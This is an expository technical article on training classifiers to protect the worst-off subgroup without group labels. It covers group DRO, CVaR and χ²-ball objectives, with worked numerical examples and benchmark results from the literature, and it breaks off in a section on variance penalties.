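# Training for the Worst-Off Group Without Group Labels: Variance Penalties, Invariant Risk and Distributionally Robust Losses

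## Groups, worst-group loss and training without group labels

Group-robust learning is a branch of machine learning that aims for models that work well on every subgroup of their data as well as on average. A loss function measures a model's mistakes by giving each prediction a number, which is low when the prediction is good. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. A probability of 0.90 gives a loss of about 0.1, 0.37 gives about 1.0 and 0.05 gives about 3.0. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training examples. If a minority supplies one per cent of the examples, it has one per cent of the weight in that average, so a model can do badly on most of the minority while raising the average only slightly.

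Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, called this combination of low average loss and high loss in a small group "representation disparity". One of their examples is speech recognition, where systems with high overall accuracy make many more errors on minority accents. They also showed that the disparity can grow with repeated retraining. Users who get poor results leave, so the next round of training data includes fewer people like them, and the retrained model does even worse for those in the group who stay.

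### Groups and spurious features

The standard illustration is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds appear against water and 95 per cent of the landbirds against land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 belong to the largest group (landbirds on land) and only 56 to the smallest (waterbirds on land).

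A *group* is a subset of the data on which performance matters. Researchers often define groups, as here, by a label and an attribute of the input. The *worst-group loss* is the highest average loss in any group, and the *worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy in any group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image classifier, on Waterbirds by ERM, its average accuracy on test images was 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent.

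The backgrounds account for the gap. A classifier that used only the background would label 95 per cent of the training images correctly and every mismatched image wrongly. The background is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in training but not in some groups or at deployment. The bird's own appearance is a *core feature*, which predicts the label in every setting of interest. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a correlation spurious if one would not expect it to hold in the same form in later data. Under that definition, the training set alone does not determine which features are spurious, and someone also has to judge where the model will be used.

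Three other datasets recur in this literature. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, which the model must classify as blond or not blond. Hair colour is correlated with gender, and blond men make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether one entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the other. Words such as "never" and "nothing" tend to accompany contradiction. In CivilComments, the model must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the label is correlated with mentions of particular demographic identities. The *WILDS* version of CivilComments (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) has sixteen overlapping groups, one for each pairing of eight identities with the toxic and non-toxic labels. ERM leaves a wide gap between average and worst-group accuracy on all three datasets. Sagawa and colleagues measured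 94.8 per cent average and 41.1 per cent worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and 82.5 against 65.7 per cent on MultiNLI; Koh and colleagues measured 92.2 against 56.0 per cent on CivilComments.

A low score on 56 images matters even if such images are rare, because the model should be fair to whoever belongs to the rare group and because the proportions may change. The training distribution is a mixture of group distributions, $P_{\text{train}} = \sum_g \pi_g P_g$, where $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$. Under *subpopulation shift*, the deployment data contain the same groups in new proportions, $P_{\text{test}} = \sum_g \beta_g P_g$. The expected loss is then an average of the group losses with weights $\beta_g$, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. A developer who wants protection against every such change should therefore minimise the worst-group loss. Koh and colleagues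 separate this problem from *domain generalisation*, where the test data come from sources absent in training, such as a new hospital.

A group can also fare badly for reasons other than spurious correlation. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three: attribute imbalance, where some attribute is rare; class imbalance, where some label is rare; and attributes that never occur in training. It identifies spurious correlation and both kinds of imbalance in Waterbirds.

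An *environment*, which is easy to confuse with a group, is a part of the data collected under one condition. Spurious relations are expected to change from one environment to another. Arjovsky and colleagues use the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well by classifying the landscape. Suppose that 95 per cent of the cows in one photographer's collection are on grass, compared with 80 per cent in another's. Each collection is an environment, and each contains all four groups (cows and camels, on grass and on sand), in different proportions. Methods that use environments depend on that difference because, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes, they assume that the spurious correlations vary between the training environments while the relations that matter for the task stay fixed.

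### Distributionally robust optimisation and group DRO

*Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) replaces the average loss with a worst case. The developer names a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of data distributions, called the *uncertainty set*, and looks for the model $\theta$ that solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on an input $x$ with label $y$. The inner maximum finds the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which the current model does worst, and the outer minimum finds the model whose worst case is mildest. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the problem is ERM again. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is very large, the maximum may fall on a distribution that no deployment would ever produce, and the model pays in accuracy elsewhere for protection against it. Nearly everything depends on the choice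 of the set.

When every training example carries a group label, there is a natural choice. *Group DRO* takes $\mathcal{Q}$ to be the known groups and all their mixtures. By the argument about weighted averages above, the inner maximum always falls on a single group (or on several that tie), so the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

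with $n_g$ the number of training examples in group $g$. This is the worst-group training loss itself.

Jumping to whichever group is worst at each step makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues move the weight gradually. The algorithm keeps a weight $w_g$ for each group, starting from some initial split, and alternates two operations. It multiplies each weight by an exponential of the group's current loss and rescales the weights so that they sum to one; it then takes an ordinary gradient step on the model, using the weighted losses. In the notation of Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, slightly adapted, the weight update is

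$$w_g^{(t)} \;\propto\; w_g^{(t-1)} \exp\!\big(\nu\, \hat R_g^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $\hat R_g^{(t-1)}$ is the group's average training loss under the previous model and $\nu > 0$ sets the speed. A group that keeps a high loss gains weight round after round until the model attends to it. For convex losses Sagawa and colleagues proved that the averaged model approaches the best achievable worst-group loss at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the number of steps $T$.

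A simpler idea is to fix the weights in advance, giving each group the same total weight whatever its size. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two, along with ERM, tuning each method over a grid of settings:

| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | ERM | Fixed equal weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

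On MultiNLI, equal weighting did worse than ERM because it overemphasised a rare group. Small groups are not always the hard ones, and group DRO shifts weight according to loss rather than size. With convex losses, under mild conditions, some fixed weighting leads to the group DRO solution, but finding it requires solving the DRO problem first. With non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, such a weighting may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

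Group DRO lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0 to 93.5 per cent, and it improves worst-group accuracy only if strong regularisation or early stopping keeps the network from fitting every training example. However, the group labels can be approximate. In one experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups in all. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent with the correct groups and 37.8 per cent for ERM.

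### Labels for everything, for a validation set, or for nothing

Papers on robustness use "without group labels" to mean different things. Yang and colleagues benchmarked twenty algorithms under three levels of labelling. Group labels on the training data greatly improved algorithms built to use them, such as group DRO, but did not help algorithms that ignore them, such as ERM.

With group labels on all the training data, a developer can compute the worst-group training loss and minimise it, as group DRO does.

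When only a small validation set has group labels, the developer can train without them and use the validation set to measure worst-group accuracy and choose settings. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. The developer uses the labelled validation set to choose how long to train the first model and how much extra weight to give those examples. Some methods also use the validation labels to help fit the deployed model's parameters. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their problem as group robustness without training-group labels. Their method learns its internal representation without group labels, but fits the classifier's final layer on the group-labelled validation data.

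Without group labels, a developer can neither measure nor minimise the worst-group loss. Hashimoto and colleagues address this case, assuming that nobody knows who belongs to which group, how large the groups are or how many there are. Researchers still keep group labels for the test set so that they can score the method, but a company or hospital without group labels could not compute that score.

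Group labels can be missing for several reasons, and the most obvious is cost. To label CivilComments by group, annotators have to mark every identity that each comment mentions and also judge its toxicity. The original collection includes about 1.5 million more comments with toxicity labels but no identity labels, which Koh and colleagues left out of their benchmark.

Law and privacy also limit the collection of group labels. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and political opinion, and rules under which American lenders must treat applicants fairly without collecting their race or sex. Because of such gaps, the American consumer finance regulator used imputed demographic data in 2013 to look for racial disparities in car loans,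 as *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) recounts. People also decline to answer, and according to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), missing answers are sometimes more common in one group than another.

Group labels are hardest to obtain for groups that nobody has thought of. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases were patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on patients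 with a drain and 0.77 on patients without one. The untreated patients are the ones in danger, and they made up only a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the test set. Demographic records would not have revealed this group. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise observes that clinically important failures in medical imaging do not always follow the categories that developers have on file.

### A numerical example

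A small example with made-up losses helps to compare methods. In the clean version, 90 per cent of the examples belong to a majority group and have a loss of 0.1 each, and 10 per cent belong to a minority group and have a loss of 1.0 each. The noisy version is the same except that 5 per cent of all examples are majority cases with the wrong label. The model gives the correct answer for these and so incurs a loss of 3 on each.

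| | Loss per example | Share, clean version | Share, noisy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correctly labelled | 0.1 | 90% | 85% |
| Majority, mislabelled | 3.0 | none | 5% |
| Minority | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| **Mean loss** | | **0.19** | **0.335** |
| **Worst-group loss** | | **1.0** | **1.0** |

Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the data, and a second model lowers the majority's loss from 0.1 to 0.01 but raises the minority's from 1.0 to 1.8. The mean loss falls from 0.19 to 0.189, so ERM selects the second model, although the minority is much worse off.

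Group DRO upweights the minority group. With equal starting weights on the two groups, $\nu = 1$ and the model held fixed to simplify the arithmetic, one update raises the minority's weight from 0.5 to 0.71, and five raise it to 0.99. Adding the mislabelled examples changes these weights little, because Group DRO averages the loss within each group before comparing groups, which dilutes the bad labels. The majority's average loss rises to 0.26, still far below the minority's 1.0, and the minority's weight reaches 0.68 after one update and 0.98 after five.

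The noisy version is harder to handle without group labels, because the examples with the highest losses are now mislabelled members of the majority. A method still has to choose a set of distributions over which to minimise the worst-case loss. If the set includes the minority's distribution, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the minority's loss, so reducing it limits how high the minority's loss can be. But if the set also includes a distribution made up of the mislabelled examples, this upper bound may be 3 while the minority's loss is 1, and training focuses on the mislabelled examples instead of the minority. We therefore need to ask of every method which distributions it takes the worst case over, and whether the real groups are among them.

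## Bounding an unknown group by the hardest examples

A developer who cannot tell which examples belong to the minority may still know its approximate size or be willing to assume a minimum. That size gives an upper bound on the minority's average loss. If the minority supplies 100 of 1,000 examples, its average loss cannot exceed the average of the 100 highest losses in the dataset, because no set of 100 examples has a higher average. The developer can compute this tail average without group labels and train the model to reduce it.

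### From a group's share to a bound on its loss

Write the population $P$ as a mixture of one group, with share $\alpha$, and everyone else:

$$P = \alpha P_g + (1-\alpha) P_{\text{rest}}.$$

The second term is never negative, so $\alpha\, dP_g \le dP$, or

$$\frac{dP_g}{dP} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

A group with a tenth of the data can therefore contain any given kind of example at most ten times as often as the population does. Now take as the uncertainty set every distribution $Q$ that obeys the same limit. The group is in the set, so its loss is at most the worst case over the set. That worst case is the conditional value at risk at level $\alpha$:

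$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{Q:\; dQ/dP \,\le\, 1/\alpha} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; x, y)].$$

$Q$ maximizes the expected loss by putting the full permitted weight of $1/\alpha$ on the examples with the highest losses until its total weight reaches 1, so it covers exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the population. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes the permitted choices of $Q$ as all subpopulations with a share of at least $\alpha$. If we know only the group's share, CVaR is the smallest valid bound on its loss, because the group might consist of exactly the hardest examples.

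CVaR comes from finance, where it measures the average loss in the worst fraction of outcomes. Its link to robustness extends to every "coherent" measure of risk, meaning one that satisfies certain consistency axioms and a continuity condition. Each such measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions, a theorem covered in the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024).

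The limit on the density ratio also limits the group's χ² divergence from the population. Expanding the square, and using the fact that the ratio averages to one under $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\tfrac{dP_g}{dP}-1\right)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\left(\tfrac{dP_g}{dP}\right)^2\right] - 1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\tfrac{dP_g}{dP}\right] - 1 = \frac{1}{\alpha}-1.$$

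The group thus lies in the ball of radius $r = 1/\alpha - 1$ around the population. The same calculation works for every $Q$ in the CVaR set, so the ball contains that whole set and its worst case is at least as high:

$$\text{group loss} \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \chi^2\text{-DRO with radius } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}-1.$$

This radius cannot be reduced, because a group whose examples never occur outside it has a divergence of exactly $1/\alpha - 1$.

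Hashimoto and colleagues, who brought the χ² ball to the problem of unknown groups, used the radius $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ instead. They bounded the squared difference at each point by its largest value and then averaged, which makes the radius much larger than necessary when the group is small. For a share of 0.1 their radius is 81 where 9 is enough, and for a share of 0.01 it is 9,801 instead of 99. The two formulas agree at a share of one half, and above that the squared one is too small to guarantee the bound. This does not affect their method, which uses the share of the smallest group. Hashimoto and colleagues chose χ² over other divergences because it is easy to optimise and did better in their trials. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, state the chain of inequalities above with the larger radius, but prefer to minimise CVaR because it is closer to the worst group's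 loss.

### The threshold

Searching over all distributions in a set would be slow. Both worst cases have an equivalent form, called the dual, in which the search is over a single number $\eta$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big] \Big\}, \qquad \chi^2\text{-DRO}_r = \min_\eta \Big\{ \eta + \sqrt{1+r}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]} \Big\}.$$

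Here $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds $\eta$, or zero if it does not.

The right-hand sides are upper bounds because, for any $Q$ and any $\eta$, the expected loss under $Q$ is at most $\eta$ plus the expected excess over $\eta$. If the density ratio is at most $1/\alpha$, the expected excess under $Q$ is at most $1/\alpha$ times that under $P$, which gives the CVaR formula. For the χ² ball, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the expected excess under $Q$ by the root mean square of the density ratio times the root mean square of the excess. The mean square of the density ratio is one plus the divergence, which gives the constant $\sqrt{1+r}$. Both bounds hold with equality at the best $\eta$.

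Examples with losses below the threshold $\eta$ have no effect on the objective or its gradient. CVaR gives every example above the threshold the same weight, while χ²-DRO weights each in proportion to how far its loss exceeds $\eta$. If the radius is so small that $\eta$ falls below every loss, χ²-DRO becomes the mean loss plus a multiple of the losses' standard deviation.

The constant differs between papers. Duchi and Namkoong put a factor of one half in the χ² divergence, so their radius $\rho$ equals $r/2$ and their constant is $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$. Hashimoto and colleagues define the divergence without the half but give the constant for the definition with it, $\sqrt{1+2(1/\alpha-1)^2}$. At a share of 0.1, this is 12.8, while the correct constant is 9.1 for their radius and 3.2 for the smaller radius. The larger constant leaves the upper bound valid but looser. It does not change the model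 they obtain for a given $\eta$, because it multiplies the entire term that depends on the model.

### Tight and loose cases

In the numerical example above, the minority has a tenth of the data and a loss of 1.0, and the noisy version adds mislabelled majority cases with a loss of 3.0. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the objectives take these values:

| | Clean: value | Clean: weight on minority | Noisy: value | Noisy: weight on minority |
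|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss (ERM) | 0.19 | 10% | 0.335 | 10% |
| CVaR at level 0.1 | 1.0 | 100% | 2.0 | 50% |
| χ²-DRO, radius 9 | 1.0 | 100% | 2.33 | 33% |
| χ²-DRO, radius 81 | 1.0 | 100% | 3.0 | 0% |

In the clean version, the hardest tenth of the data is the minority, so each objective equals the minority's loss and behaves like group DRO without needing group labels. Switching to the second model, which ERM selected, would raise both CVaR and χ²-DRO from 1.0 to 1.8, so minimizing either one rules out that model.

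In the noisy version, the hardest tenth consists of all the mislabelled examples and half of the minority, so CVaR is the average of 3.0 and 1.0, which is 2.0. For χ²-DRO with radius 9, the best threshold is one third, and examples are weighted in proportion to how far their loss exceeds it. The excess is 2.67 for a mislabelled example and 0.67 for a minority example, a ratio of four to one. There are half as many mislabelled examples as minority examples, so they receive two thirds of the total weight, and the objective is $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 3.0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1.0 = 2.33$. This exceeds CVaR because the χ² ball limits the density ratio only on average. The mislabelled examples have 13.3 times their usual weight, whereas CVaR caps the weight at ten times. A distribution made up entirely of mislabelled examples has a divergence of 19, which is within the larger radius of 81, so at that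 radius the minority no longer contributes to the objective.

A loose bound can lead training to select the wrong model. Suppose a more cautious classifier lowers the loss on the mislabelled examples from 3.0 to 2.0 but raises the minority's loss from 1.0 to 1.5. CVaR falls from 2.0 to 1.75, and χ²-DRO with radius 9 falls from 2.33 to 1.83. Training with either objective therefore selects the cautious classifier, even though the minority's loss is 50% higher.

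The CVaR bound equals the group's loss exactly when nobody outside the group has a higher loss than anybody inside it. In practice, the bound is close when losses vary mainly between groups and loose when they vary widely within a group. Hashimoto and colleagues make the same point about their χ² bound, which is loosest when $\alpha$ is small and a group does well on average but has a tail of high losses about as large as the minority. Training then focuses on the tail of a group that was already well served.

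CVaR is guaranteed to bound the minority's loss only if the assumed share is no larger than the true one. If the developer assumes 0.2 when the minority's share is 0.1, CVaR in the clean version is 0.55, which is below the minority's loss of 1.0. Assuming too small a share keeps the guarantee but puts more weight on the largest losses. With an assumed share of 0.05, CVaR in the noisy version is 3.0 and depends only on the mislabelled examples.

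A developer can sometimes estimate the share without learning who belongs to the group. Li and colleagues suggest randomised response, an old survey technique. Each participant tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the participant tosses again and answers "female" for heads and "male" for tails. When women make up a share $\alpha$, the expected share of "female" answers is $\beta = \tfrac14 + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}$, so $\alpha = 2\beta - \tfrac12$. If 30 per cent answer "female", women are about a tenth of the participants, and no single answer reveals anyone's sex. The technique works only for an attribute that somebody has thought to ask about, so it would not have uncovered the patients without chest drains.

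### Training on random batches

Modern models learn by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the parameters using a small random batch of examples each time. This works for ERM because the average loss on a random batch equals, in expectation, the average loss on the whole dataset. This isn't true of a tail average, because whether an example is in the tail depends on the losses of all the other examples. A direct method must therefore evaluate every training example before each update.

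The duals can avoid this problem. For a fixed $\eta$, the CVaR dual is an ordinary average over examples, so stochastic gradient descent can update the model and $\eta$ together. Hashimoto and colleagues handle χ²-DRO by fixing $\eta$, minimising the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$, and searching over $\eta$; for convex losses, a binary search finds the best value. Running gradient descent on the model and both dual variables together is less reliable for the χ² ball, because the second variable in its general dual multiplies and divides the loss terms. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that earlier work had found this method unstable and that it failed to converge in practice.

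Levy and colleagues analysed a simpler procedure, which treats each batch as if it were the whole dataset. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a batch of 50, it updates the model on the five examples with the highest losses. On average, the batch CVaR underestimates the true CVaR. In the clean version of the numerical example, a batch of ten contains no minority example 35 per cent of the time, and its highest loss is then 0.1. The expected CVaR is therefore 0.69 for batches of ten, compared with a true value of 1.0. It rises to 0.89 for batches of 100 and 0.97 for batches of 1,000. Levy and colleagues proved that, in general, this bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ for a batch of size $n$. For the χ² ball, the bound is of order $\sqrt{(1+r)\log n / n}$. It improves to $1/n$ if the objective subtracts a penalty for the divergence of $Q$ from $P$ instead of using a fixed radius.

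Levy and colleagues also devised an estimator that removes almost all the bias with little extra computation. It usually draws a small batch and occasionally a much larger one, and corrects the gradient using the difference between the large batch's estimate and those from its two halves. For convex losses, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ in CVaR then takes on the order of $1/(\alpha\epsilon^2)$ gradient evaluations, however large the dataset. They proved that no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee for gradient descent on the dual is on the order of $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ evaluations, which is a hundred times as many for a group that makes up one per cent of the data.

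In experiments, the plain batch method still outperformed the corrected one, whose estimates were too noisy. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained networks, using a set of 60,000 handwritten and 600 typed digits and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Training with batches of 50 to 5,000 examples took 9 to 36 times less computation than training with the full dataset to come within 2 per cent of the best objective value. On the digits, the robust objectives lowered the worst subgroup's loss by 17.5 to 27 per cent compared with ERM, with negligible harm to the average. On ImageNet, accuracy in the ten worst classes rose by about four points, while average accuracy fell by about one point and average loss rose by up to 10 per cent. The gains were much larger in loss than in error rate.

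### Minorities that shrink between rounds of training

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted the bound for a system that a company retrains on data from its own users. In their model, group $k$ has an expected $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ users in round $t$, of whom a fraction $\nu(R_k)$ stay. This fraction decreases with the group's loss $R_k$. A constant number $b_k$ of new users then arrive:

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\big(R_k^{(t)}\big) + b_k.$$

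This is the feedback loop described earlier, and it can develop even in a system that starts out fair. Suppose that users in one group want the answer −1 and users in an equally large group want +1, that the loss is the squared distance from the answer given, and that a fraction $e^{-R}$ of each group stays, where $R$ is the group's loss. ERM answers 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If the second group then gains a small excess of $d$ users out of a total of $S$, ERM's answer moves to $d/S$, the second group's loss falls to about $1 - 2d/S$ and the first group's rises to about $1 + 2d/S$. After the departures, the excess is about $3d/e$, or $1.10\,d$. The imbalance grows by about a tenth each round until the system serves one group and fails the other.

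The general condition for instability compares two sensitivities. For $K$ groups that start with equal sizes and equal losses $R$, ERM is unstable if

$$\rho_{\max}\big(\nabla L\, H^{-1} \nabla L^\top\big) \;>\; \frac{K\,(1-\nu(R))}{-\nu'(R)}.$$

The left side measures how much the groups' losses change when their proportions change slightly. Here $\nabla L$ contains the gradient of each group's loss, $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The right side measures the stability of the user population, which is low when many people stay and when their decisions depend strongly on the loss. In the example with two answers, the left side is 4 and the right side is about 3.4.

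*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve during this process, because the group with poor results counts for less and less in the average. The loop can also start for reasons other than errors. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models users who leave because the system treats people within their own group unequally, and describes conditions under which one group's retention keeps rising while the other's falls.

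Minimising the χ² worst case can break the loop. If the worst-case loss stays low enough for every group to keep a share above the assumed minimum, the bound continues to apply in every later round. Hashimoto and colleagues proved this but acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify in practice, so they tested the method in a simulation. They drew two clusters of points with different labelling rules. One linear classifier served both clusters well, but the best linear classifier for either cluster alone was right only half the time on the other. Each round brought 1,000 new users per cluster, and users left in proportion to the error rate. Under ERM, accuracy began high on both clusters, but in most runs it fell rapidly on one of them after about 300 rounds. With the robust objective, tuned for a minimum share of 0.2, accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent. Accuracy on the minority was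 still 75 per cent when its share was reduced to one per cent.

They then studied an autocomplete system with human users. The training data were 366,361 tweets in two dialects, African-American English and what the study calls Standard-American English. The researchers trained simple language models, which predict the next word from the current one, on five mixtures of the dialects. They used both ERM and DRO on each mixture, which gave ten systems. Each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the help of one system, then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system again. The researchers used feedback from 1,000 users for the retention and satisfaction figures in a simulation of repeated training.

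DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slight decreases for the majority. The ratings came from real people, but the researchers simulated users leaving over time and assigned each worker a dialect to type instead of recruiting its speakers. Hashimoto and colleagues found the minority's high satisfaction counterintuitive. Comments suggested that users valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss did not quite match what they cared about.

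The researchers call the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the high-loss examples it protects may not coincide with the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination. They also warn that an adversary could create high-loss examples that look just like a minority group. Traditional robust statistics discards such outliers, whereas DRO gives them more weight.

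### Uniform performance and its price

Duchi and Namkoong studied the same family of objectives with the broader aim of uniform performance, meaning a model that does reasonably well on nearly all inputs. Their simplest result concerns a population in which 90 per cent of values are scattered around −1 and 10 per cent around +1, and a model that predicts a single number under squared loss. ERM predicts the overall mean, −0.8. As the assumed share $\alpha$ approaches zero, the CVaR solution approaches 0, the point that minimises the larger of the two groups' losses. The method finds this point without using any information about the groups. The result requires the noise to be the same in both groups, so it does not apply to data where only one group has mislabelled examples.

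They tested χ²-DRO on the mixture of handwritten and typed digits, with a radius of $\rho = 50$. This is $r = 100$ when the divergence is defined without the factor of one half, enough to cover any group with a share of about one per cent or more. When typed digits made up a tenth of the training data, the error on them fell from 2.1 per cent under ERM to 0.6 per cent. When they made up one per cent, the error fell from 6.0 to 5.2 per cent across all typed digits and from 10.7 to 5.8 per cent on the digit 9, one of the hardest. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped by at most 0.2 points. With no typed digits in training, the benefit was small and uneven. The error on typed digits fell from 17.4 to 16.8 per cent overall but rose from 35.6 to 38.4 per cent on the digit 6. A worst case over reweightings of the training data offers no guarantee for kinds of example that the data do not contain.

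Protection against small groups also requires more data. CVaR on $N$ examples depends on about $\alpha N$ of them. At the minority's share in Waterbirds, that is 56 images out of 4,795. Duchi and Namkoong worked out how quickly the learned model's worst-case loss approaches the best achievable one for a family of divergences with an exponent $k$. The χ² divergence has $k = 2$, CVaR is the limit of large $k$, and smaller values of $k$ give larger uncertainty sets. For bounded losses the gap shrinks as

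$$n^{-1/\max(k_*,\,2)}, \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a faster rate in general. For χ² this is the familiar $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the gap takes four times the data. At $k = 1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, and halving the gap takes eight times the data. The slower rates arise because rare examples with high losses can dominate the worst case, and a sample may contain few of them or none.

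*Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) shows that whether one sample size can be enough to estimate the worst-case loss for every population depends on how steeply the divergence rises for large density ratios. For CVaR and χ², it rises faster than the ratio, and a single sample size is enough to reach a given precision for every population. Total variation, another common distance between distributions, rises only in proportion to the ratio, so its uncertainty set allows a fixed amount of weight on an event however rare the event is. An event with probability $p$ can therefore raise the worst-case loss by a fixed amount, but a sample of fewer than $1/(2p)$ examples will probably miss it. Since $p$ can be arbitrarily small, no sample size is enough for every population.

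Tests on real data show that a small share hurts accuracy. Li and colleagues gave CVaR and χ²-DRO the true share of the smallest group on four fairness benchmarks. On UCI Adult, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, that share was 4.8 per cent. CVaR reached 75.1 per cent average and 69.9 per cent worst-group accuracy, and χ²-DRO did about the same. A related method that keeps a minimum weight on every example reached 82.1 and 76.9 per cent. On CelebA, with groups defined by gender and age, worst-group accuracy was 45.9 per cent for χ²-DRO, 64.8 for CVaR and 90.3 for the method with a minimum weight. Li and colleagues attribute CVaR's poor results to how few examples it uses, and χ²-DRO's to the size of its ball. The squared formula gives a radius of about 165 on CelebA, where 13 would cover the smallest group, so a smaller ball might have done better.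 On UCI Adult, χ²-DRO had a lower average test loss than the method with a minimum weight but was less accurate, with many more examples just on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

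## Penalising the variance of the loss

If the radius of a χ² ball is small enough, the worst-case mean loss over the ball equals the ordinary mean loss plus a multiple of the losses' standard deviation. Statisticians had already studied this sum as a way to choose a model from limited data when only the average loss matters. The multiple suited to that purpose is very different from the one suited to protecting the worst-off group.

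### A margin for sampling error

A model's average loss on a sample is an estimate of its average loss on the population, and the estimate is more precise when the losses vary little. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the sample contains $n$ independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard guarantee, puts the true mean at most $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ above the sample mean with probability at least $1-\delta$. That margin is the same for every model. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that depends on the sample variance $V_n$:

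$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] \;\le\; \hat\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the sample mean. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, Hoeffding's margin is 0.039. The new margin is 0.017 for a model whose losses have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.052 for one with a standard deviation of 0.5.

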